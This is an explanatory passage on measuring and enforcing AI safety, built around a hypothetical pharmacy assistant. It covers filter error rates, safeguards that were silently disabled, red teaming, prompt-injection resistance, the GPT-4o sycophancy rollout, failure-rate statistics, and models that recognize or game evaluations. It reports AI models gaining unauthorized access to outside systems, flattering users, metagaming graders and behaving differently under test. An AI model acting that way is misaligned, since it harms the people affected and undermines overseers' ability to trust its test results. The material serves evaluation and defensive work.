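When v is tiny, this result depends mostly on f. Reducing false flags to 0.05% would cut the number of harmless requests blocked to about 500 and make 16% of all blocks correct. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change that share. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds accordingly, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

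An average false-flag rate also doesn't show which users get blocked. The window probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. At the pharmacy, a message from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets would be among the harmless ones that most resemble violations.

False alarms matter less if a flag leads to a review instead of a refusal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after replying. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. The assessment also comes too late to stop the reply. Some misuse is visible only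 across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic tool that looks for such misuse, for business customers who don't let the company retain their data. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

### When two filters miss the same things

If one filter misses 5% of violations, it is tempting to add a second and expect them to miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The correct formula is:

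Pr(both miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the two filters' errors are independent. Usually some violations are hard for both.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 violations, 500 are in a language that appeared rarely in the training data of either filter. Each filter misses 80% of those 500 and about 1% of the other 9,500, for an overall miss rate of about 5%. Both filters miss 320 of the 500 hard cases (80% of 80%) and about one of the others. That is almost 13 times the 25 shared misses expected if the filters' errors were independent across the whole set. False alarms nearly add up. If either filter can block a message and each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, together they can block almost 10,000 harmless messages in a million.

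Filters that work in different ways should be less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The errors were still correlated, so multiplying the filters' miss rates to estimate their combined miss rate would overstate the protection.

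A filter can also share a blind spot with the model. In the earlier example, wrong labels led to 200 overdose replies a month, and the output filter caught nine in ten. But if that filter checks each reply against the label the search returned, it will approve all 200, because each reply matches the wrong label. About 201 overdose replies would then reach customers every month instead of 21. To catch them, the filter would have to look up the label separately, using the order number.

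### Checking that a safeguard runs

A catch rate measures a filter's performance only while the filter is running. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had undergone thousands of hours of attack testing, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), their blocking was off for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the only way to find the problem afterward was to go back to the raw transcripts.

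Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through these platforms. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. This is fairly reassuring about the contractors, though it relies on another classifier. The check doesn't show whether similar flags exist elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them.

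The pharmacy's engineers can check for this by listing every route to the model, including the phone app, the staff test page, automatic retries and any backup provider. They can test each route by sending a harmless phrase that the filter must block. They can also compare the number of replies sent with the number of filter decisions recorded, as long as the two counts come from separate logs.

Testing the whole application from outside, as Goh and colleagues recommend, shows what a user would receive. They tested two government chatbots this way, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants. But this kind of test can miss a disconnected filter, because if the model refuses every test prompt, the filter has nothing to catch. Engineers should also temporarily replace the model with a few lines of code that always return a forbidden reply, and check whether anything blocks it.

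A filter may also fail to return a result in time. In November 2026, the makers of SGLang, a program for serving models, and the company Reflection AI published load tests as part of the Project Iris release. According to the summary in AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), the server's standard memory cleanup dropped 18.38% of safety checks with 64 simultaneous users. With protected memory handling, the server produced 59.95 million tokens over six hours without missing a check. Reusing stored results to save computation can have a similar effect. Servers often do this for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt, and a probe that needs fresh activations for that text may have nothing to read.

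The damage depends on what the application does when no score arrives. If it lets the message through, losing 18.38% of checks at random would cut the violations stopped in the earlier example from 95 to about 78 and raise the number missed from 5 to about 22. If it blocks the message, it refuses almost 184,000 of the million customers. The pharmacy might hold back dosing answers until a check succeeds but answer questions about opening hours without one. Somebody has to choose the behavior and test it at the busiest expected load.

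Server load can also change whether a model refuses a request. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can switch the response to a borderline request from refusal to compliance or the reverse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined 55 cases already suspected of being unstable. The outcome changed in 22 of them with the standard server software, and in none with a setting that makes results independent of the batch. Across 15 models, the changes showed no detectable overall tendency to reduce safety. The paper recommends testing refusals on the exact software and batch setting that customers will use.

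An output filter has to check the same text that the customer reads. If code inserts the maximum dose after the filter has run, the filter will have approved a sentence with the dose missing. A filter may also receive only the latest message, the beginning of a long document, or a reply before it is translated. If an application displays a reply as the model generates it, the customer may read a dangerous sentence before the filter stops the reply.

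### Models that run without the public safeguards

AI companies sometimes turn safeguards off on purpose. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards and before much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said this may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any. Companies have confirmed turning safeguards off for particular tests. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

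Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and that they were intentionally running without cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Testing without these safeguards makes sense because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. But it leaves isolation and the model's own restraint as the main protections, and both failed in these cases.

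### Enforcing rules outside the model

The best argument for enforcing rules outside the model is that some of them can be exact. A refund limit in code applies however a message is worded, engineers can test it without the model, and it still works if the company changes model provider. Classifiers are not exact, but a company can update them faster than it can retrain a large model. They may also account for most of a system's resistance to attack. Cunningham and colleagues thought it reasonable to compare classifiers that guarded two different Claude models because earlier work had found that the classifier mattered more than the model behind it. Kramár and colleagues turned to monitoring because training models to refuse harmful requests had not proved robust enough.

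These results concern forbidden subjects, where a refusal is an acceptable outcome. The pharmacy's customer needs a correct answer, and blocking a wrong one doesn't provide it. A filter needs much of the same medical knowledge as the model to detect when a reply omits an important warning, and such a filter has failure rates of its own. An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each look permissible.

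The laboratory incidents are evidence against relying on safeguards alone. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, which better isolation could address, but it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Isolation could not have prevented those actions without removing the access that the test required.

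For the dose rule, the pharmacy needs both a model that rarely breaks it and a filter with its own copy of the label. It should ask its provider for failure rates with and without the provider's filters. The rate with filters applies on a normal day, but the pharmacy also needs the rate without them because the filters may not run on some routes or during busy hours.

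## Safety evaluations before release

The failure rates the pharmacy needs come from evaluations that a provider runs before releasing a model. Providers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. In every evaluation, the model replies to prompts, a grader judges each reply against some standard, and the judgments together produce a score or a verdict. What an evaluation can reveal depends mostly on where the prompts come from and who grades the replies.

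### Fixed question sets

In a fixed-question evaluation, every model gets the same prompts. The main safety sets in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) derive from real conversations. The model writes a reply, a grader checks whether the reply or any action breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of cases with no violation. OpenAI ran these tests without its safeguards outside the model, so the scores describe the model alone. It also tested the model on legitimate requests about sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

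OpenAI built the evaluation sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It forecasts rates for ordinary traffic with deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay past conversations.

Fixed prompt sets are good at showing whether a new model has become worse at something the developer already worries about, but they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody wrote a prompt for. A set also becomes saturated once every model gets nearly everything right, and it then can't separate a good model from a better one. OpenAI introduced its harder sets for this reason. It advises against comparing most scores across system cards because policies, graders and data change between them.

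The score can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a health evaluation, because it had misconfigured the test.

A company can generate test prompts from its own written policies. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) describes a commercial tool from his company, Aymara, that turns a policy into adversarial prompts and uses a language model to mark each reply pass or fail. The 20 models' average scores across ten policies ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Each policy had only 25 prompts, so a single reply moved a model's score on that policy by four percentage points.

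The wording of the policy matters as much as the number of prompts. Contreras's rule on professional advice requires a clear disclaimer and discourages specific, high-stakes recommendations. Under this rule, a vague reply with a disclaimer could pass even if it left out the maximum dose, the one fact the pharmacy's customer needs, while an assistant that correctly quoted the maximum without a disclaimer would fail.

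### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model break its rules. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were almost guaranteed to score low, and comparing them with Astra probably exaggerates the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether Astra had learned to resist attacks other than those it trained on.

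Other attackers read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. Here a model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability a, the chance of passing would be:

(1 − a)ⁿ

OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection, in which outside content such as a web page contains malicious instructions, and reports that resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the new rate, a model would withstand 100 independent attempts 81% of the time, compared with 2% at the old rate, but it would withstand 1,000 only 12% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who repeats the same attack.

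Red teaming can find failures that take effort to provoke, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would encounter them. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety if the testers lacked skill, time or access.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside test of several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, before OpenAI released the model on November 17, 2026. With full production safeguards, the system refused every request for help with evading biological screening. With the outer classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same kind of test. Testers with access only to the complete product would have missed this loss of protection in the model itself.

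SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. That is a good result, but refusals of new requests would be stronger evidence, because a developer can fix the behavior a test exposed without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Expert spot checks

In a spot check, an expert talks to the model and judges whether anything seems wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these sessions, informally called "vibe checks", as a way to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss. The expert supplies the prompts and grades the replies, so they can follow up on an odd answer immediately and notice faults that no written rule covers. The result is often an opinion rather than a number, and other experts may disagree with it.

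Experts can also grade work that people produce with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such exercise from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on two technical scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise also exposed subtle errors of judgment, such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant, which a program that checked only whether the citations existed would have missed.

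Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. If a company doesn't set that score in advance, it can interpret the same results as either crossing the threshold or falling short of it.

### Audits in which one model probes another

People can hold only a limited number of long test conversations, so automated audits use a language model to test another model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing command-line agents, describes an earlier tool called Petri. A researcher describes a suspected behavior, such as hiding mistakes from users. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the user, and simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls over many turns. A related tool, Bloom, examines one kind of misbehavior in more depth.

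Anthropic uses an audit of this kind as a broad check on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company tested in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the summary in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The investigator model could write the system prompt, write responses on the tested model's behalf, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model scored each session on about 30 kinds of behavior.

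This method is suited to finding failures that develop over a conversation or involve tools. For the pharmacy, an auditor could invent a product label, pose as a customer in pain and press for a higher dose, then rewind the conversation and try again as a nurse. The audit can also show that a new model is worse than an older one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behavior.

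An average score can hide rare but severe misbehavior. Suppose a judge rates misbehavior from 1 to 10, and two of 2,300 sessions get a 10 while the rest get a 1. The average is 1.008, so someone has to read the worst transcripts.

The judge may also be biased, especially if it comes from the same family as the tested model. Anthropic checked whether Claude models score a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to the summary in *Section 4b*, the effect was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism. This check only covers favoritism toward a name, so it would not catch a judge that approves a wrong answer about a drug because it shares the tested model's mistaken belief.

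Simulated people and tools also make evaluation results less certain, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic classified one Mythos 5.1 result, on running influence campaigns, as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and its targets were simulated. Researchers can check auditors by giving them models with planted flaws.

### Trials on a small share of users

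In an A/B test, a provider gives a new model to a small group of users and compares its results with the current model's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users write the prompts and grade the replies without set criteria. Anthropic also has its own staff try models first, and its June 2026 system card lists informal reports from this pilot use alongside the results of internal monitoring.

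Because the prompts are real, a trial can uncover problems that no tester imagined. It is bad at finding harms that users enjoy or can't recognize. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that she can safely take two more tablets may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

Trials also miss rare failures. If the pharmacy sent 1% of a month's messages to a new model, the model would answer about 1,000 dosing questions. If it recommended an overdose in one of every 10,000 such answers, the trial would most likely contain no overdose recommendations. If the trial did contain one, a real customer would have received it.

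### How grader errors distort a low rate

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer exactly, but all graders make mistakes on free text. When violations are rare, most of the replies they flag can be harmless, just as most of a filter's blocks can be. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of 100,000 replies. A grader that catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies flags 100 violations and 999 harmless replies. About nine in ten of the 1,099 flagged replies are harmless. The measured failure rate is 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. In general, if p is the true rate, c the share of violations that the grader catches, and f its false-positive rate, the measured rate q is:

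q = p × c + (1 − p) × f

A tester who knows c and f can work backward to the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

When violations are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. With a measured rate of 1.1% and perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1% implies a true rate of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.8%, the true rate is 0.3%. False positives also make models harder to compare. With a false-positive rate of 1%, if the next model broke the rule three times as often, its measured rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

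People can reread the 1,099 flagged replies and throw out the false alarms, but this won't find violations that the grader passed. If it missed 30 of the 100, they would be scattered among almost 99,000 passed replies, and someone who reread 1,000 of those at random would probably find none. It is more efficient to write several hundred replies with known violations, mix them in, and count how many the grader catches. Invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test probably overestimates the catch rate.

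### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had question sets, safety tests, expert testers and user trials in place when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which told users what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. Memory also contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

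OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. Its results on the question sets were generally good, including on those about behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

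The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas the users affected by sycophancy meant no harm and often liked the responses.

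A simple version of the missing test would show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and count how often it praised the plan more when it was the user's. The test would also need to include long conversations. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

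The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on much the same user feedback as the training. Training had pushed the model toward replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then measured, among other things, how many it earned. A flattering model does well in both, so the test was less independent than it looked.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, add an opt-in test phase for some releases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

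Giving testers' impressions more weight seems right, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how reliable those impressions are. If experts feel that something is off about most new models, including the good ones, their unease before this release was weak evidence of a problem. A provider could check how reliable testers are by recording their impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterward.

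### Why a published score may not carry over

The pharmacy's assistant runs with a system prompt that the provider's tests didn't use. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, than with no system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models had become worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai prompt. A pharmacy that builds on either model doesn't get that prompt, so its assistant would handle these conversations less well unless the pharmacy wrote a similar instruction.

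The safeguards active during testing also differ, sometimes within one document. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety test sets without outer safeguards but tested its behavior toward teenagers with the protections for that age group in place. A customer has to check which safeguards were active for each result.

The mix of questions matters even if the setup is identical. If a share s₁ of an application's messages are of one kind, on which the model fails at rate r₁, and so on for the other kinds, the overall failure rate is:

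r = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose a model fails on 5% of hard questions and 0.01% of easy ones. Its failure rate would be 5% on a test with only hard questions, but about 0.06% in an application where 1% of questions are hard. If the provider published both rates, customers could calculate the overall rate for their own mix of questions, as long as their prompt and documents didn't change the rates. The provider probably has no failure rate for questions the model answers from the pharmacy's labels.

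### Building tests for one application

The pharmacy therefore has to write some of its own tests. Goh and colleagues recommend listing risks from existing frameworks and the relevant law, then considering how each would appear in the particular product. Their list for government chatbots covers undesirable content, specialized advice and political content. One example under medical advice is a question about taking Panadol, a brand of paracetamol, with an antihistamine. A tax chatbot may fail the test by answering that question at all, while the pharmacy's would fail by answering it wrongly.

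Goh and colleagues suggest reviewing the list of risks with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. The pharmacy should also include a pharmacist, who would notice that two cold medicines can contain the same drug. Goh and colleagues also advise splitting a risk into smaller ones only if these need different fixes. Retrieving the wrong label and misreading the right one should be separate entries, since the first calls for a better search and the second for a better model or prompt.

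| Risk | Test | Grader | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply exceeds the maximum on a correct label | Dosing questions with the right label supplied | A language model that sees the label; a pharmacist rereads flagged replies | Change the model or prompt, or have code insert the dose |
| The search returns another product's label | Questions about products with similar names | A program that compares product codes | Repair the search |
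| Two products contain the same drug | Questions that name both products | An answer key written by a pharmacist | Add ingredient data to the prompt |
| A false or planted request triggers a refund | Claims on other people's orders; instructions hidden in retrieved pages | A program that checks whether money moved | Tighten the limits in code |
| The assistant refuses a harmless question | Ordinary questions about doses and side effects | A language model that detects refusals | Loosen the prompt or filter |

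Each prompt should resemble what customers write and test a single risk. Goh and colleagues include Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, because models trained mainly on Western text may handle it badly. The pharmacy would use local brand names, misspellings and messages from worried parents. It can then make the prompts harder in steps, starting with a plain question, then a customer who claims to be a nurse, then a message that uses a known jailbreak.

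The pharmacy needs to test the complete application from outside and also run the test where the model is given the right label. Without the second test, it can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or the search.

The pharmacy has to depart furthest from the method of Goh and colleagues in grading. They often treat a refusal as a sign of safety, and found language models the most effective at detecting refusals across their two chatbots. By that standard, an assistant that declined every dosing question would get a perfect score but be useless. The pharmacy's grader has to compare each stated dose with the label, even when the dose is phrased awkwardly, as in "one every four hours". Goh and colleagues also advise readers to "evaluate the evaluator" by comparing its grades with people's, so the pharmacy should compare the grader's results with pharmacists' before relying on it.

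Goh and colleagues give no general passing score. They suggest using the first results as a baseline, reading the failures to decide whether they are tolerable, and testing again after release. For the dose rule, the pharmacy would do better to set a limit before it sees any results, because a baseline taken from a bad assistant makes a slightly less bad one look acceptable. A launch may still be acceptable despite a poor score if something outside the model, such as a login requirement, makes the attack unlikely in practice. Some risk may also remain after a perfect score. The score is a share of selected prompts, many of them deliberately hostile, so the pharmacy can't use it to estimate how many overdoses to expect in a month.

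## Estimating how often a model will fail in use

To forecast how many overdoses its assistant will recommend in a month, the pharmacy needs a very large number of test questions, in the same mix as real ones. An assistant that breaks the dose rule once in 100,000 replies has a 90% chance of answering 10,000 test questions without breaking it.

### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose that a model breaks the rule with probability p on each reply, and that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that n replies contain no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of:

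(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a failure rate above that bound would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. The probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

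| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a month at that rate, in 2 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2 |

Even after 300,000 tests without a failure, the pharmacy could not rule out about 20 failures a month. In general, if an application handles N messages a month and passes n tests without a failure, the upper bound on monthly failures is 3N/n. To show that it should expect less than one failure a month, a company therefore has to test about three months' worth of traffic without a failure, whatever its monthly volume.

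One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. The pharmacy can't correct the fault behind one failure and count the other 299,999 tests as a run without failures, because the corrected assistant is a different system that needs its own test. Repeating the test until a run has no failures doesn't work either, because an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 replies has a 5% chance of passing one run of 300,000 but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

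Assistants that fail less often than the permitted rate can still often fail this test. One that breaks the rule once in 200,000 replies, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6 million.

Checking 300,000 replies at one minute each would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours, so the pharmacy would have to use an automated grader. If that grader caught only 70% of violations, the bound would rise to 3/(0.7n).

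### When tests repeat one another

The pharmacy might try to save work by writing 1,000 questions and running each one 300 times. If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add no information. The pharmacy would really have 1,000 tests and a bound of 0.3%, which is 300 times weaker than it appears. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests with this formula:

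n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. With 300 runs per question, a correlation of 0.1 makes 300,000 tests equivalent to about 9,700 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 1 in 3,200. The formula is only a rough guide when failures are this rare, and ρ can't be estimated from the results if no test fails, so counting distinct questions is safer.

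Failures tend to cluster. In the radiology study described earlier, most models chose a dangerous answer on the same 15 questions. Questions can also be related in less obvious ways, for example because they all concern one product, or because a language model wrote them and kept producing variations on a few ideas.

### When customers ask different questions

The bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then:

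r_use = Σ D_use(x) × f(x) ≤ k × Σ D_test(x) × f(x) = k × r_test

The bound becomes 3k/n. Suppose questions about children's doses make up 2% of the test but 10% of messages during a flu outbreak, and nothing else about the questions changes. Then k is 5, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 weakens to 1 in 20,000.

If the pharmacy starts selling a product that no test question mentioned, k is infinite and the bound no longer holds. Suppose 1% of questions are about the new product and the assistant gets one in 1,000 of those wrong. This adds 1 failure per 100,000 questions, which equals the original bound on failures across all questions.

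### When the model recognizes the test

This arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make that assumption false. Researchers often look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one large reinforcement learning run. Some of the alignment training in the same research at least doubled evaluation awareness.

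Models also reason about how a test will score them, which researchers call metagaming. In examples from OpenAI, one model guesses that the scoring may depend on certain keywords, and another tries to work out which answer will count as correct.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied AI agents at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, although a model that recognizes a test might be expected to behave better in it. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

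Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article from a consultancy, describes a similar experiment at OpenAI with the model GPT-6.1 Sol and reports that a score can swing by 74 points. That number is secondhand, but Hsu and Arnesen's experiment is good evidence for the effect because they deliberately changed the stated purpose rather than only observing which models guessed it wrong.

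The pharmacy's tests could overestimate or underestimate how often the assistant fails in use. Given a label for the wrong product, the assistant might treat the question as an arithmetic exercise and calculate a dose, even though it would have pointed out the mismatch to a real customer. Or it might treat the question as a safety test and check the label more carefully than usual. The pharmacy doesn't know which of these happened, so it can't correct the score by adding a fixed margin.

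A model that mentions tests less often in its written reasoning may not be less aware of them. Its awareness may instead be harder to see, a point Apollo Research made about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news outlet Forkast. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, because it reasons about grading criteria more often than its predecessor did. But evaluators could read that reasoning, so it can't by itself show that the model hides anything.

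### Replaying real conversations

One way to avoid both an unrealistic mix of questions and obvious signs of a test is to take the questions from real use, as deployment simulation does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
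2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grader prompt for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

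Unlike most safety evaluations, this method has a last step that lets anyone with access to the data check whether the forecast was right. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops as a user reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or the encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

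They also left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from the API, the service through which companies like the pharmacy use a model. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that OpenAI's forecasts apply to its assistant, but it could replay its own records through the new model. Unlike a trial on live traffic, a replay wouldn't send customers dangerous answers. Three months of records would supply 300,000 dosing questions. If the new model never broke the dose rule in its replies, the pharmacy could rule out a rate above about one overdose a month, provided that the questions were independent and next month's were similar.

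### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and for metagaming.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
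|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly recognized traditional evaluations by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for an evaluation, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

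These results are encouraging, but the comparison was easy for the simulation. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so everything before the last reply was exactly as it had been in real use. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies come from its predecessor, and the new model could recognize the replay from a difference in style. Averages over all conversations are also a poor guide to the rare ones in which a model has a chance to do something seriously wrong, and those might look the most like tests.

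### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with predictions from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are built around cases that earlier models handled badly. In 13 comparisons between one model and the next, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these comparisons (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

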